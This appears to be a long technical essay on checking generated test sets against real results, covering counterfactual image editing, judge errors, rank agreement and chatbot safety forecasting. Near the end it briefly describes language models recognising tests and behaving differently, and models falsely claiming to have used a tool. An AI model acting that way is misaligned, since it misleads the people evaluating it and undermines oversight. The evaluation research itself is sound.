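Researchers who build image editors have turned several of these checks into standard measures. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three from the mathematics of cause and effect. Their measure of composition is the distance between an image and its copy after m edits that ask for no change:

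composition = d(x, f(f(… f(x))))

One check runs the editor on an image without changing any attributes, then measures the distance between the result and the original, such as the average difference between pixels. Repeating this edit makes small faults, such as a slight blur, grow until they are easy to see. Reversibility measures how close the image comes to the original after an edit and its opposite, for example from brown eyes to green and back. Effectiveness measures whether the edited image has the requested attribute, usually by running another trained model on it.

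*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) added realism and minimality, which is the absence of unnecessary changes. It measures realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and so can't identify individual implausible images. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes stricter tests of composition, such as whether adding glasses and then a hat gives the same picture as adding both at once.

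An editor can score well on some of these measures and still be useless. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program which always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility. Only effectiveness reveals the problem, and measuring it depends on the judge. Monteiro and colleagues warn that a judge trained on data in which two attributes usually occur together may rely on the wrong one.

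Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, tested a judge against known answers. They simulated brain scans of 2,002 people, each with and without a small deformation in one region, so they knew exactly what a correct edit would look like. If z is the true difference between the two scans, pixel by pixel, and z̃ is the difference that a generator produces, then

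effectiveness E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

amplification A = √(‖z̃‖² − E²‖z‖²)

E is 1 when the generator makes the full intended change, and A is the size of all its other changes. For example, if the correct edit changes three pixels by (10, 0, 0) and the generator changes them by (9, 3, 4), E is 0.9 and A is 5.

By these measures, a generator called HVAE was better than one called MACAW, which made the intended change less consistently and altered more of the rest of the brain. But the judge, a classifier trained to detect the deformation, found it in 98.0 percent of MACAW's images and 83.9 percent of HVAE's. The classifier had recognised the deformation in every true edited scan, so a judge that makes no mistakes on correct images can still be misleading on generated ones. An auditor who relies on an automated judge should have people check some of its decisions on the generator's output.

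### What reviewers found in accepted cases

Ravuru and Srivastava had a human reviewer check 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, 50 of them to sentence pairs and 50 to online comments. The label was still correct in 94 (45 sentence pairs and 49 comments), and the edit had properly removed the pattern in 98. The five sentence pairs that failed the label check were borderline, and a more lenient reviewer would have passed them all. In one kind of error, changing "never" to "rarely" softened the text without clearly reversing its meaning.

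Small errors like these can still affect the result. If a tenth of the edits weaken a contradiction and the classifier rightly lowers its probability by 30 points on those, they alone bring the average drop to three points, UNMASK's threshold for confirming a shortcut.

UNMASK's judge did worse on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which people often disagree. It matched the majority of human annotators on 80.3 percent of 1,350 items, and the best of the six models tested reached 81.6 percent. The judge accepted 72.7 percent of correct labels and rejected 84.1 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, if 90 percent of the generator's edits keep the correct label, nearly 98 percent of the accepted edits will. If only half of the generator's edits keep it, 82 percent of the accepted edits will. The quality of an accepted set therefore depends on the generator as well as the filter, and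 an auditor can't assume that UNMASK's 94 percent still applies after switching to a new generator or a harder task.

A review of mathematics problems gave similar figures. For *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace a rule in each problem with an invented one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication. Unlike the green-eyes edit, replacing a rule should change the correct answer. Three PhD students reviewed 50 of the problems and rated 93.34 percent as unambiguous and 94.67 percent as solvable.

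On the altered problems, the accuracy of two small language models fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent and from 74.8 to 41.2 percent. Even if no problem was both ambiguous and unsolvable, these flawed problems would make up 12 percent of the reviewed sample, less than half of either drop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite familiar rules instead of reasoning from new ones. As a control, an auditor could test the models on the same problems with the ordinary rule spelled out in equally elaborate wording. This would make the conclusion safer by showing how much of the drop came from the wording.

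### Correcting for wrong labels

An auditor who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can correct a failure rate for them. Suppose a classifier has two possible answers and makes errors independently of whether the label is wrong. Let f be its true failure rate and e the share of wrong labels. The classifier disagrees with the label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

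D = f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e

When the classifier and the label are both wrong, they agree, and the error is invisible. Solving for f gives

f = (D − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the green-eyes example, D is 12 percent. If 6 percent of the labels are wrong, the true failure rate is

(0.12 − 0.06) / (1 − 2 × 0.06) = 6.8%

The classifier makes about 68 real errors in 1,000 pictures. Sixty-four of them are among the 120 disagreements between the classifier and the labels, and the other four are hidden by wrong labels. The classifier was right on the remaining 56 disagreements. Nearly half the failures listed from a set with 94 percent correct labels can therefore be false alarms.

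The estimate is also very sensitive to e, the share of wrong labels. Finding six wrong labels in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 3 to 12 percent. At 3 percent, the corrected failure rate is 9.6 percent, and at 12 percent it is zero. When real failures are about as rare as wrong labels, a sample of 100 cases is too small to estimate the corrected rate reliably.

### Why searches collect wrong labels

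The formula no longer works when the auditor searches for edits that change the model's answer. Suppose a search tries ten edits on every photograph, each with a 6 percent chance of changing the correct answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 46%

A perfect classifier changes its answer whenever the correct answer changes. The search would therefore report a failure on 46 percent of the photographs, even though the classifier made no mistakes. Putting D = 0.46 and e = 0.06 into the formula gives an estimated true failure rate of about 45 percent, when it should be zero. The 6 percent is the share of wrong labels among all the edits the search tried, but the search kept the edits most likely to have wrong labels.

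A search that follows gradients can be worse. ZOOM penalizes edits that change the correct answer, but people in its user study still judged that the correct answer had changed for 6 to 12 percent of its edited faces.

The simplest remedy is to draw the sample for human review from the reported failures. If reviewers confirm 70 out of 100 randomly chosen failures, the auditor can estimate that about 70 percent of all the reported failures are real. VLTest's developers checked their reported failures this way. UNMASK's audit sampled accepted edits whether or not they had changed the classifier's answer. That suits its purpose of measuring an average effect, but the 94 percent figure would not apply to a list of only the edits that changed the answer.

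### One scorer in several roles

Automated checks are weaker when the same model does several of them, as CLIP did in ZOOM. Vendrow and colleagues also used CLIP twice, to filter their generated pictures and to compare them with pictures from Bing. CLIP scored the generated pictures as better matches for their captions, but that score alone would be poor evidence of quality, because CLIP might consistently mistake some other texture for grass. Crowd workers provided better evidence when they found both the object and the requested change more often in the filtered pictures than in the unfiltered ones.

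Circularity can also hide failures. Suppose 100 generated pictures all contain a dragonfly, and CLIP fails to recognise it in 20 of them. A target model built on CLIP might fail on 15 of those 20 and on five of the other 80, a true failure rate of 20 percent. If the auditor uses CLIP to remove pictures without a visible dragonfly, it will wrongly discard those 20, and the measured rate will fall to five in 80, or about 6 percent. Reviewing only the accepted pictures wouldn't reveal this, so auditors should also review a sample of the rejected ones.

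Ravuru and Srivastava chose a generator and a judge from different model families so the judge would be less likely to favour the generator's work. This helps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same material and can make the same mistakes.

### Keeping only the hard cases

Some test sets consist of cases that other models got wrong. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures, such as a backpack in a wheat field, by combining 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. The generated pictures were, if anything, easy for one version of CLIP, which classified 94 to 96 percent of them correctly, compared with 75 percent of real ImageNet photographs.

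Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures on which four models, three of them versions of CLIP, had all failed. People removed the invalid pictures, leaving 4,835. Another version of CLIP, not used in the selection, scored 21.9 percent on them, compared with 68.0 percent on ImageNet. This shows that models share failures, which makes the set useful for finding weak points. But the 46-point drop is a poor measure of how much unusual backgrounds or materials harm a model.

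When Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to real ImageNet photographs, the same version of CLIP scored 11.1 percent, even lower than on the generated pictures. Selecting hard cases can therefore produce the whole drop without any generated images.

Scores for models that answer in text need particular care. Zhang and colleagues gave these models two options for each picture, the correct object and the wrong answer CLIP was most confident in. LLaVA scored 49.7 percent, about the same as guessing. An auditor who builds a set this way should publish the score on the full pool next to the score on the hard cases.

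This selection also concentrates bad pictures, just as a search for flips does. If a picture labeled "backpack" contains no backpack, all four models will probably get it wrong and it will stay in the set. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed people to check the selected pictures. In a second round of review, 679 crowd workers reached 91.09 percent agreement.

### Separating the classifier from the generator

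Even a correctly labelled case may reveal more about the generator than about the target model. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generative model to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. Suppose a generator changes a scan until a classifier's answer switches from "healthy" to "tumour", and the new scan has a bright patch and a different skull shape. The classifier may have reacted only to the patch, and the generator may have changed the skull because bright patches and that skull shape occurred together in its training data.

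Their alternative edits existing scans instead of using a generator. It starts with scans that the classifier has labelled as showing a tumour and finds, for each one, a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label. For a new scan labelled healthy, it finds the most similar scan in this collection. It then gradually shifts the values in a small area of the new scan towards those of the minimal set in the matching scan. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger area. The process is deterministic, and the auditor can confine it to a chosen region.

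Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin lesion images. With tight limits on how different the edited image could look, it changed the classifier's answer on 85 percent of the brain scans, more than either of two generative methods. With looser limits, it succeeded on 67 percent of the skin lesion images, and the generative methods overtook it when larger changes were allowed. The comparison favours their method, which searches for small changes, because only small changes count as successes.

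However, one generator, a GAN, edited brain scans so heavily that each was further from its original, measured pixel by pixel, than 99 percent of pairs of different scans in the dataset were from each other. The edited scans were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned only one way to change the answer. An auditor can check for this by comparing the distances between edited images with the distances between their originals.

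Because the method doesn't use a generator, it needs a varied collection of images that the classifier has labelled as diseased, and it can only use patterns that appear there. It also gives up clinical plausibility, which Kelly and colleagues consider unnecessary for studying a classifier's decisions. But if the altered scan doesn't look like any real brain, a doctor can't say whether "tumour" is the wrong answer. So the method can show what a classifier reacts to, but not how many of those reactions are errors.

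## How well generated images predict real test results

A generated test set can pass all of these checks and still give the wrong result. Suppose an auditor edits snow into 1,000 street photographs, confirms that the labels are still correct, and finds that a classifier's accuracy falls from 94 to 86 percent. Real snow might lower accuracy by two points, or by 20. The auditor can't tell which is true by looking at the edited pictures, because a person and a classifier may react to different things in them. To find out, the auditor has to compare the result with the classifier's accuracy on real photographs of snow.

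Several research groups have recently compared results from generated images with real test results, for X-rays, faces, drone pictures and robots. Their main figures are hard to compare because the groups measured agreement in different ways.

### Four measures of agreement

In a hypothetical example, real snow lowers the accuracy of four classifiers by one, two, three and four points. The table shows how well three sets of generated pictures might predict these drops.

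| | Real change | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | −1 | −11 | −4 | +4 |
| Classifier B | −2 | −12 | −3 | +3 |
| Classifier C | −3 | −13 | −2 | +2 |
| Classifier D | −4 | −14 | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation | | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Kendall's rank measure | | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Agreement in direction | | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | | 10 points | 2 points | 5 points |

The correlation, or Pearson's r, measures how closely the real and generated changes follow a straight line:

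r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where xᵢ is the real change for classifier i, yᵢ is its change on the generated pictures, and the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Kendall's rank measure, τ, has the same range but uses only the order. It takes every pair of classifiers and checks whether the two tests agree on which one did better:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

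Agreement in direction is the share of classifiers for which both tests show a rise or both show a fall. The mean absolute error is the average of |xᵢ − yᵢ|, the absolute difference between the predicted and real changes.

A buyer using Set 1 would choose the most robust classifier but greatly overestimate how much harm snow does. Set 2 has the smallest error but puts every pair of classifiers in the wrong order. A buyer using Set 3 would also choose the most robust classifier, but would believe that snow improves all four classifiers.

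Correlation and Kendall's measure are equal in this table, but they can differ widely. A single very weak model, or two clusters of results, can produce a high correlation even if the test ranks most of the models badly.

### Changing the scanner in an X-ray

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether edited X-rays can predict how a pneumonia classifier will perform on another manufacturer's scanner, or on patients of the other recorded sex. The edits come from a causal generative model, which starts from a diagram of what influences what. In this diagram, scanner type and recorded sex influence the image but not each other.

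The model first infers a set of latent variables from an X-ray and its recorded attributes. These are numbers that describe whatever the attributes don't account for, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. The auditor then replaces one attribute, for example by changing the scanner from Philips to IDC, another manufacturer. Finally, the model decodes the same latent variables with the new attribute:

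x′ = g(u, a′)

where u stands for the latent variables, a′ for the altered attributes and g for the decoder. Because u stays the same, the new image should largely keep the patient's anatomy and take on the look of the other scanner.

The real images came from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays. Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers on images from one manufacturer or one sex and tested them on the other. They selected the real test images so that each group had the same mix of pneumonia and age as the original test set. Each generated set had the same size and share of pneumonia cases as its real counterpart. Matching the share of pneumonia cases matters because of their performance measure, average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks pneumonia images above the rest. It tends to fall when pneumonia is rarer, even if the classifier is no worse.

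For comparison, the researchers also applied five standard distortions to the original test images: changes to gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, brightness and sharpness, and added blur. In a second experiment, they used classifiers that sort mammograms from the EMBED collection into four categories of breast density. They trained these classifiers on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from three others.

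| Change | Correlation | Kendall's measure | Agreement in direction | Best distortion: correlation, Kendall's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% | about 0.47, at most 0.36 |
| Both at once, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.44, 0.43 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% | lower correlation |

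The edited images were clearly better than the distortions at predicting whether performance would rise or fall. Classifiers did worse on Philips images but better on IDC images than on their original test sets, and the distortions did not predict the improvement. On Philips, the edited images had a mean absolute error of 0.017 in average precision, compared with 0.041 for the best distortion. On IDC, blurring had a slightly smaller error than the edited images, 0.031 compared with 0.032.

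For mammograms, the edited images underestimated how much performance fell. Performance here means AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image from a category above a random image from outside it, averaged over the four categories. On one scanner, the 2000D, the edited images missed the real change by an average of 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 of the best distortion. On another, the Clearview, the error was 0.003 for the edited images and 0.013 for the best distortion. An auditor could have learned from the edited images that performance would fall on the 2000D, but not by how much.

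The distortions were also a fairly weak baseline because Stammel and colleagues applied each one at a single fixed strength. They point out that the right strength probably varies between datasets and models. A stronger blur might have predicted the size of a drop better, but an auditor without real test results wouldn't know which strength to choose.

### What a correlation of 0.93 leaves out

The correlation for scanners combines results from two shifts that moved performance in opposite directions, so it can be high even if the generated images rank the classifiers wrongly on each scanner. For example, three classifiers might lose 4, 5 and 6 points on one scanner when the predicted losses are 6, 5 and 4, and another three might gain 4, 5 and 6 points on a second scanner when the predicted gains are 6, 5 and 4. The predicted order is reversed on both scanners, yet the correlation across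 all six results is 0.95. Kendall's measure is 0.2, which is above zero only because nine of the 15 pairs compare a classifier that lost points with one that gained them.

Something similar may have happened with the real scanners. Stammel and colleagues trained three types of network three times each for each of the two shifts, giving 18 classifiers and 153 pairs. In 81 of these pairs, one classifier was tested on Philips images and the other on IDC images. If every classifier did worse on Philips and better on IDC, as the averages suggest, the edited images ordered all 81 pairs correctly just by predicting the direction of each change. A Kendall's measure of 0.49 then implies that they ordered only 33 of the other 72 pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the 36 expected by chance.

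This is somewhat less serious than it sounds, because some of those 72 pairs are the same type of network trained twice from different random starting points, and an auditor would rarely care which is better. The real order is also uncertain, because the real test sets held only 121 and 153 pneumonia cases. But a hospital choosing between classifiers for one new scanner still can't rely much on the 0.93.

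The other chest X-ray results are stronger. For recorded sex, the reported figure implies that the edited images correctly ordered at least 49 of the 72 pairs that faced the same shift. When scanner and sex changed together, they correctly ordered at least 89 of 144. Stammel and colleagues report the correlations without significance tests because the pooled results share networks, training procedures and test images.

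The generator's training data also included images from the target scanners. The data covered both manufacturers and both sexes, but excluded the patients in the test sets and the pneumonia labels. The method therefore can't predict performance on a scanner that nobody has used yet. It needs many images from that scanner, with the scanner type recorded, but the auditor doesn't have to label them or match them by disease and age.

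An auditor with such unlabelled images could also try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its confidence on them, without generating anything. The study didn't include that comparison, and Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their distortions are not the only alternative. They also caution against interpreting the results for recorded sex as purely biological. If men and women in PadChest tended to be X-rayed under different conditions, the generator may change those conditions along with the anatomy.

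### A shortcut that an ordinary test set hides

Generated images can also reveal a weakness that the available real images conceal. Chest X-rays are usually taken from behind (the PA view) when the patient can stand, and often from the front (the AP view) when the patient is too ill to stand. A classifier can therefore learn to use the view as a shortcut for diagnosing a disease, and this shortcut will raise its score on a test set with the same pattern.

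In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on ten versions of a dataset, with an increasingly strong link between X-ray view (PA or AP) and effusion. In the least biased version, 18 percent of the PA images and 10 percent of the AP images showed effusion. In the most biased version, 81 percent and 0.6 percent did. The test images had the same bias as the training images. Xing and colleagues then used a generator to switch the view of each test image and counted how often the classifier changed its answer.

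The rate of changed answers rose from 11 percent at the lowest bias to 47 percent at the highest, while AUC on the real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten versions. Xing and colleagues also tried flips, small shifts and colour changes that did not change the view, and the rate for those images stayed flat. The classifiers had therefore become sensitive to the view in particular, rather than to image changes in general.

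Some of the damage also showed up in the ordinary test. In a separate run with three levels of bias, AUC on real images fell from 0.84 to 0.70 as the rate of changed answers rose from 7 to 59 percent. But an auditor normally has one classifier rather than a series with known biases to compare. The switched views show the auditor where to look for the cause, whereas an AUC of 0.70 might only mean that effusions are hard to see.

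This experiment compares results on the edited images with a known bias rather than with results on a real reference set, because no patients were X-rayed in both views. The edits also change more than the view. In a check of the generator, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only about 73 percent of images after a change of view, though some of the mismatches were its own mistakes. Some of the changed answers may therefore be correct responses to an altered lung, which could also help explain why the rate of changed answers was 11 percent at the lowest bias. An auditor who found a rate of 20 percent on a single classifier would need to compare it with a less biased classifier before attributing much of that rate to the shortcut.

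Another check by Xing and colleagues suggests that rankings are more dependable than absolute scores. They used six classifiers to test whether several generators had succeeded in adding or removing an effusion. The classifiers ranked the generators in nearly the same order, but on identical images the new generator's success rate was 32 percent with one classifier and 47 percent with another.

### Rebuilding the edited scene

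The most direct way to check an edited picture is to build the scene it shows, as Leclerc and colleagues did with their 3D renderings. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) did this for the software that controls a two-armed robot. The team took a camera image of a table and used an image editor to make one change: a coloured cloth in the background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. A video model then generated eight seconds of what the robot's cameras would see as the software moved its arms, and people judged whether the task had succeeded. Finally, the team set up the same scenes with real objects and ran the real robot.

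For the version of the software that did best on familiar scenes, the toys had the least effect, the background more, and the unfamiliar object the most, in both the generated videos and the real tests. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but across only a handful of conditions, and the predictions were consistently too low. All versions of the software did so badly on unfamiliar objects that it was hard to rank them.

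The team measured agreement in order with the mean maximum rank violation, which gives more weight to mistakes between conditions that really differ. Kendall's measure would count swapping two nearly equal conditions as heavily as swapping the easiest and the hardest. For each condition, the mean maximum rank violation finds the wrongly ordered pair with the largest real gap, then averages those gaps over all conditions. The result was 0.06, so the worst mistake for each condition involved a real difference of about six percentage points on average.

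### Faces of people who don't exist

The largest recent comparison covers face recognition, where privacy law makes real test sets awkward to keep. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones. Each model had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. The synthetic datasets contain no counterfactual pairs, so the comparison can show whether models rank in the same order on generated images as on real ones, but not whether an edit isolates the effect of a single attribute such as hair length.

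Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions in the two rankings. Like Kendall's measure, it runs from −1 to 1, but it gives more weight to a model that moves many places. The table shows five of the 12 synthetic sets, with averages over four error measures and the real sets. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance to five of the real sets (lower is closer).

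| Synthetic set | Correlation | Rank correlation | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.90 | 0.87 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.90 | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| CemiFace | 0.87 | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.64 | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.46 | −0.52 | 230–352 |

The two worst sets, ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE, were designed for evaluation, while the two best, MorphFace and Vec2Face, are training datasets. Different people in ControlFace10k look too much alike, and some pairs in SynMulti-PIE show the same person so differently that no reasonable model could match them.

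Similarity to real images did not identify the best generated sets. CemiFace was closer to the real images than MorphFace or Vec2Face, but its ranking of the models was much less accurate. Very large distances from the real images coincided with poor results, so an auditor could use distance to reject a bad set, but not to choose between plausible ones.

SynMulti-PIE also shows that a generated set can correlate strongly with real sets and still fail to rank models as they do. On one error measure, its correlation with the real sets averaged 0.85, but its rank correlation averaged −0.10. A few much weaker models probably did badly on every set, which was enough to produce the high correlation even though SynMulti-PIE could not order the rest. An auditor who saw only the 0.85 might have trusted the set to choose between good models.

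Real test sets aren't perfectly correlated with each other either, so their correlations are a fair standard for the synthetic sets. On the strictest error measure, the average rank correlation between one real set and the others ranged from 0.58 to 0.78. Among the synthetic sets, MorphFace reached 0.79 and Vec2Face 0.77. The standard is, if anything, demanding, because several of the real sets share photographs, which should make their correlations unusually high.

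The error rates themselves carried over less well. Accuracies on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from the real accuracies by about three percentage points on average. The gap was 24 points on the strictest measure, which is the share of genuine pairs that a model rejects when its threshold is high enough to accept no false ones. A buyer could use either set to choose a model for a border gate, but would learn little about how many travellers the gate will wrongly turn away.

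Identifying the two good sets also required real data, because neither their makers' intentions nor the look of the images would have singled them out. The median rank correlation among the 12 sets was about 0.63. Some of the 24 models may also have had an advantage on generated images because they were trained entirely on synthetic faces, including some made with Vec2Face.

### When models change places

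In principle, a generated test set can rank models correctly without closely resembling real data. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) shows mathematically that model comparisons can still be correct when the synthetic and real distributions differ. Roughly, this requires the difference to affect the competing models in similar ways, which it often doesn't, particularly if the models were trained on different data.

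In *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained one vehicle detector on KITTI, a set of real street scenes for testing driving software, and another on BDD100K, a different collection of real driving images. On real KITTI images, the KITTI detector scored 0.985 out of 1 and the BDD100K detector scored 0.642. On Virtual KITTI, a copy of some of those scenes made in a game engine, the KITTI detector scored 0.759 and the BDD100K detector scored 0.885. The KITTI detector had presumably adapted to details of the real images, perhaps the camera's colours or sharpness, that the copy doesn't reproduce. An auditor using the copy to choose a detector for those streets would have chosen the worse one.

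*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme experiment in which image generators recreate 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, and a classifier learns from correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. The classifier can do well on the synthetic images and badly on the real ones, so testing it only on synthetic images would miss the failure. No honest developer would train a classifier this way, but the experiment shows that a classifier can tell even close imitations from real photographs and treat the two differently.

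Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 types of generated change at five strengths, and found that the ranking of the classifiers depended on both the type of change and its strength. They controlled the strength by training small add-ons to an image generator, which can increase snow, for example, from a light fall until it covers the object. If classifier A is better in light snow and classifier B in heavy snow, an auditor who asks a generator for "snow" and gets heavy snow will recommend B even to a city that gets only light snow. Matching the strength of the generated snow to the city's weather requires at least some real photographs from there.

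Filtering can also distort the size of the effect. When Dünkel and colleagues removed images that no longer showed the right object, a filter based only on CLIP also discarded 36 percent of the valid images in their labelled sample, mostly hard ones. The classifier's accuracy then seemed to fall less than it did on human-approved images. A filter that combined CLIP with a second image model discarded 12 percent of the valid images and gave a result closer to the one from human-approved images.

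### Two drone tests with opposite results

An auditor therefore needs a way to decide whether a generated set is good enough for a particular choice. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, propose one and apply it to two sets of drone pictures. They fix the list of models, each model's settings and the main score in advance, and allow no tuning on the generated images. They then rank the models on both the real and the generated set, and compare the two rankings.

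The first set tests whether models can find debris on roads. Its score is F1, which combines the share of debris that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The second tests whether models can detect pedestrians and vehicles. Its score is a version of average precision that also measures how accurately models place boxes around these objects. All scores below are out of 100.

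| Task | Model | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| Pedestrians and vehicles | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians and vehicles | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| Pedestrians and vehicles | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
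| Pedestrians and vehicles | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

For road debris, every model scored lower on the generated images but the order stayed the same, so Kendall's measure is 1. In the second test, every detector scored higher on the generated images, and the best detector on real images came last. Faster R-CNN lost its lead over each of the other three, which reverses three of the six pairs. Kendall's measure is therefore

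τ = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0

The mean absolute error is almost the same in both tests, at 12.6 and 12.8 points, although the scores are not directly comparable. This error did not change the ranking of the debris models, whose scores on real images differ by up to 27 points. The four detectors score within about two points of each other, so even a small difference in how the generated images affected them could have changed their ranking.

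The reversal would therefore also make little difference to a buyer, since choosing RF-DETR for its score on the generated images would lose 1.3 points on the real ones. The rank violation measure from the robot study comes to about 1.8 points here, lower than the six points the robot team reported as a success. The second drone test looks like a complete failure by Kendall's measure, but the rank violation measure suggests that the detectors were too similar for the choice to matter much.

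#### Preserved, reversed and unresolved pairs

Small test sets can also rank models correctly by luck. Zhi and colleagues therefore estimate how much the gap between any two models' scores might vary. They draw images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate all the scores. They do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the gaps, separately for the real and the generated images.

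A pair of models counts as preserved if both ranges lie entirely on the same side of zero, meaning that both tests clearly favour the same model. It counts as reversed if the ranges lie entirely on opposite sides of zero, and as unresolved if either range includes zero.

Three of the six road debris pairs were preserved, three were unresolved, and none were reversed. The preserved pairs are the ones that include Gemini. The test therefore supports choosing Gemini, but the perfect Kendall's measure overstates how much is known about the ranking of the other three models. Zhi and colleagues also drew 10,000 random subsets of 76 generated images, to match the number of real images. Gemini came first in every subset, and the full ranking matched the ranking on real images in 71 percent of them.

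They did not apply these labels to the second test, so its three reversals are only differences in measured scores and might disappear under resampling. The test's 1,610 real images reduce that risk, but the gaps between the detectors are small.

Even the successful set did not reproduce the models' mistakes. Rex-Omni reported about two nonexistent pieces of debris per real image, compared with ten per generated image. An auditor could use this set to choose a model, but not to estimate how often a road crew would respond to a false alarm.

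#### What went into the successful set

The two sets differed in so many ways that it is uncertain why only one kept the order. For the generated debris set, an image editor added debris to real drone footage of city roads. The real and generated debris sets also averaged almost the same number of objects per image, 5.49 and 5.51.

The other set came from a company's internal generator and showed five kinds of scene, including illegal fishing and street vending. For the model comparison, Zhi and colleagues paired it with VisDrone, a general collection of real drone images, so the different scenes, rather than the generator, may explain part of the disagreement.

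They also compared the company's generated images with real images of the same five kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81 percent of the real illegal parking images and in none of the generated ones. In three of the five kinds of scene, only about 1 percent or fewer of the generated objects were small enough to fall within the size range of the smallest quarter of objects in the real images. Small objects are often the hardest to detect from a drone, which may help explain why all four detectors scored higher on the generated images.

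The road debris set also took a good deal of human work. After an automated screener rejected blurred or implausible images, a person reviewed each one that remained. Annotators drew boxes around the debris by hand, and a second person checked every image for missing objects and badly placed boxes. The final set had 200 images and 1,101 boxes. With the generator, the team did not have to find 200 stretches of road with debris, but it still needed 76 real images with 417 labelled objects to find out that the set could be trusted.

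## How well generated prompts predict behaviour in use

An auditor of a chatbot also needs real user requests to check generated prompts against, but these are in the developer's logs. So outsiders don't know what share of users ask about medicines, homework or their neighbours, and the failure rate depends heavily on those shares.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1 percent of conversations about medicines and in 0.01 percent of all others. If 2 percent of conversations are about medicines, the failure rate is

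0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.01% = 0.030%

or about 30 conversations in 100,000. An auditor whose generated prompts are flawless, but who makes 10 percent of them about medicines, would estimate 109 in 100,000.

Unlike image classifiers, language models may also detect, or even state in their output, that they are being tested, which is called test recognition. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it behaves with users. If it does, the results will not predict its behaviour in use, even if the test has the right mix of requests.

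### Replaying real conversations

A developer can reduce both problems by reusing its own users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They picked random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or false claims about having used a tool. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates.

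The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so "in use" here means the remaining part of ChatGPT's traffic.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. The first was a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for safety testing, which covers nine of the 20 behaviours. These prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had chosen them because they made earlier models misbehave. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

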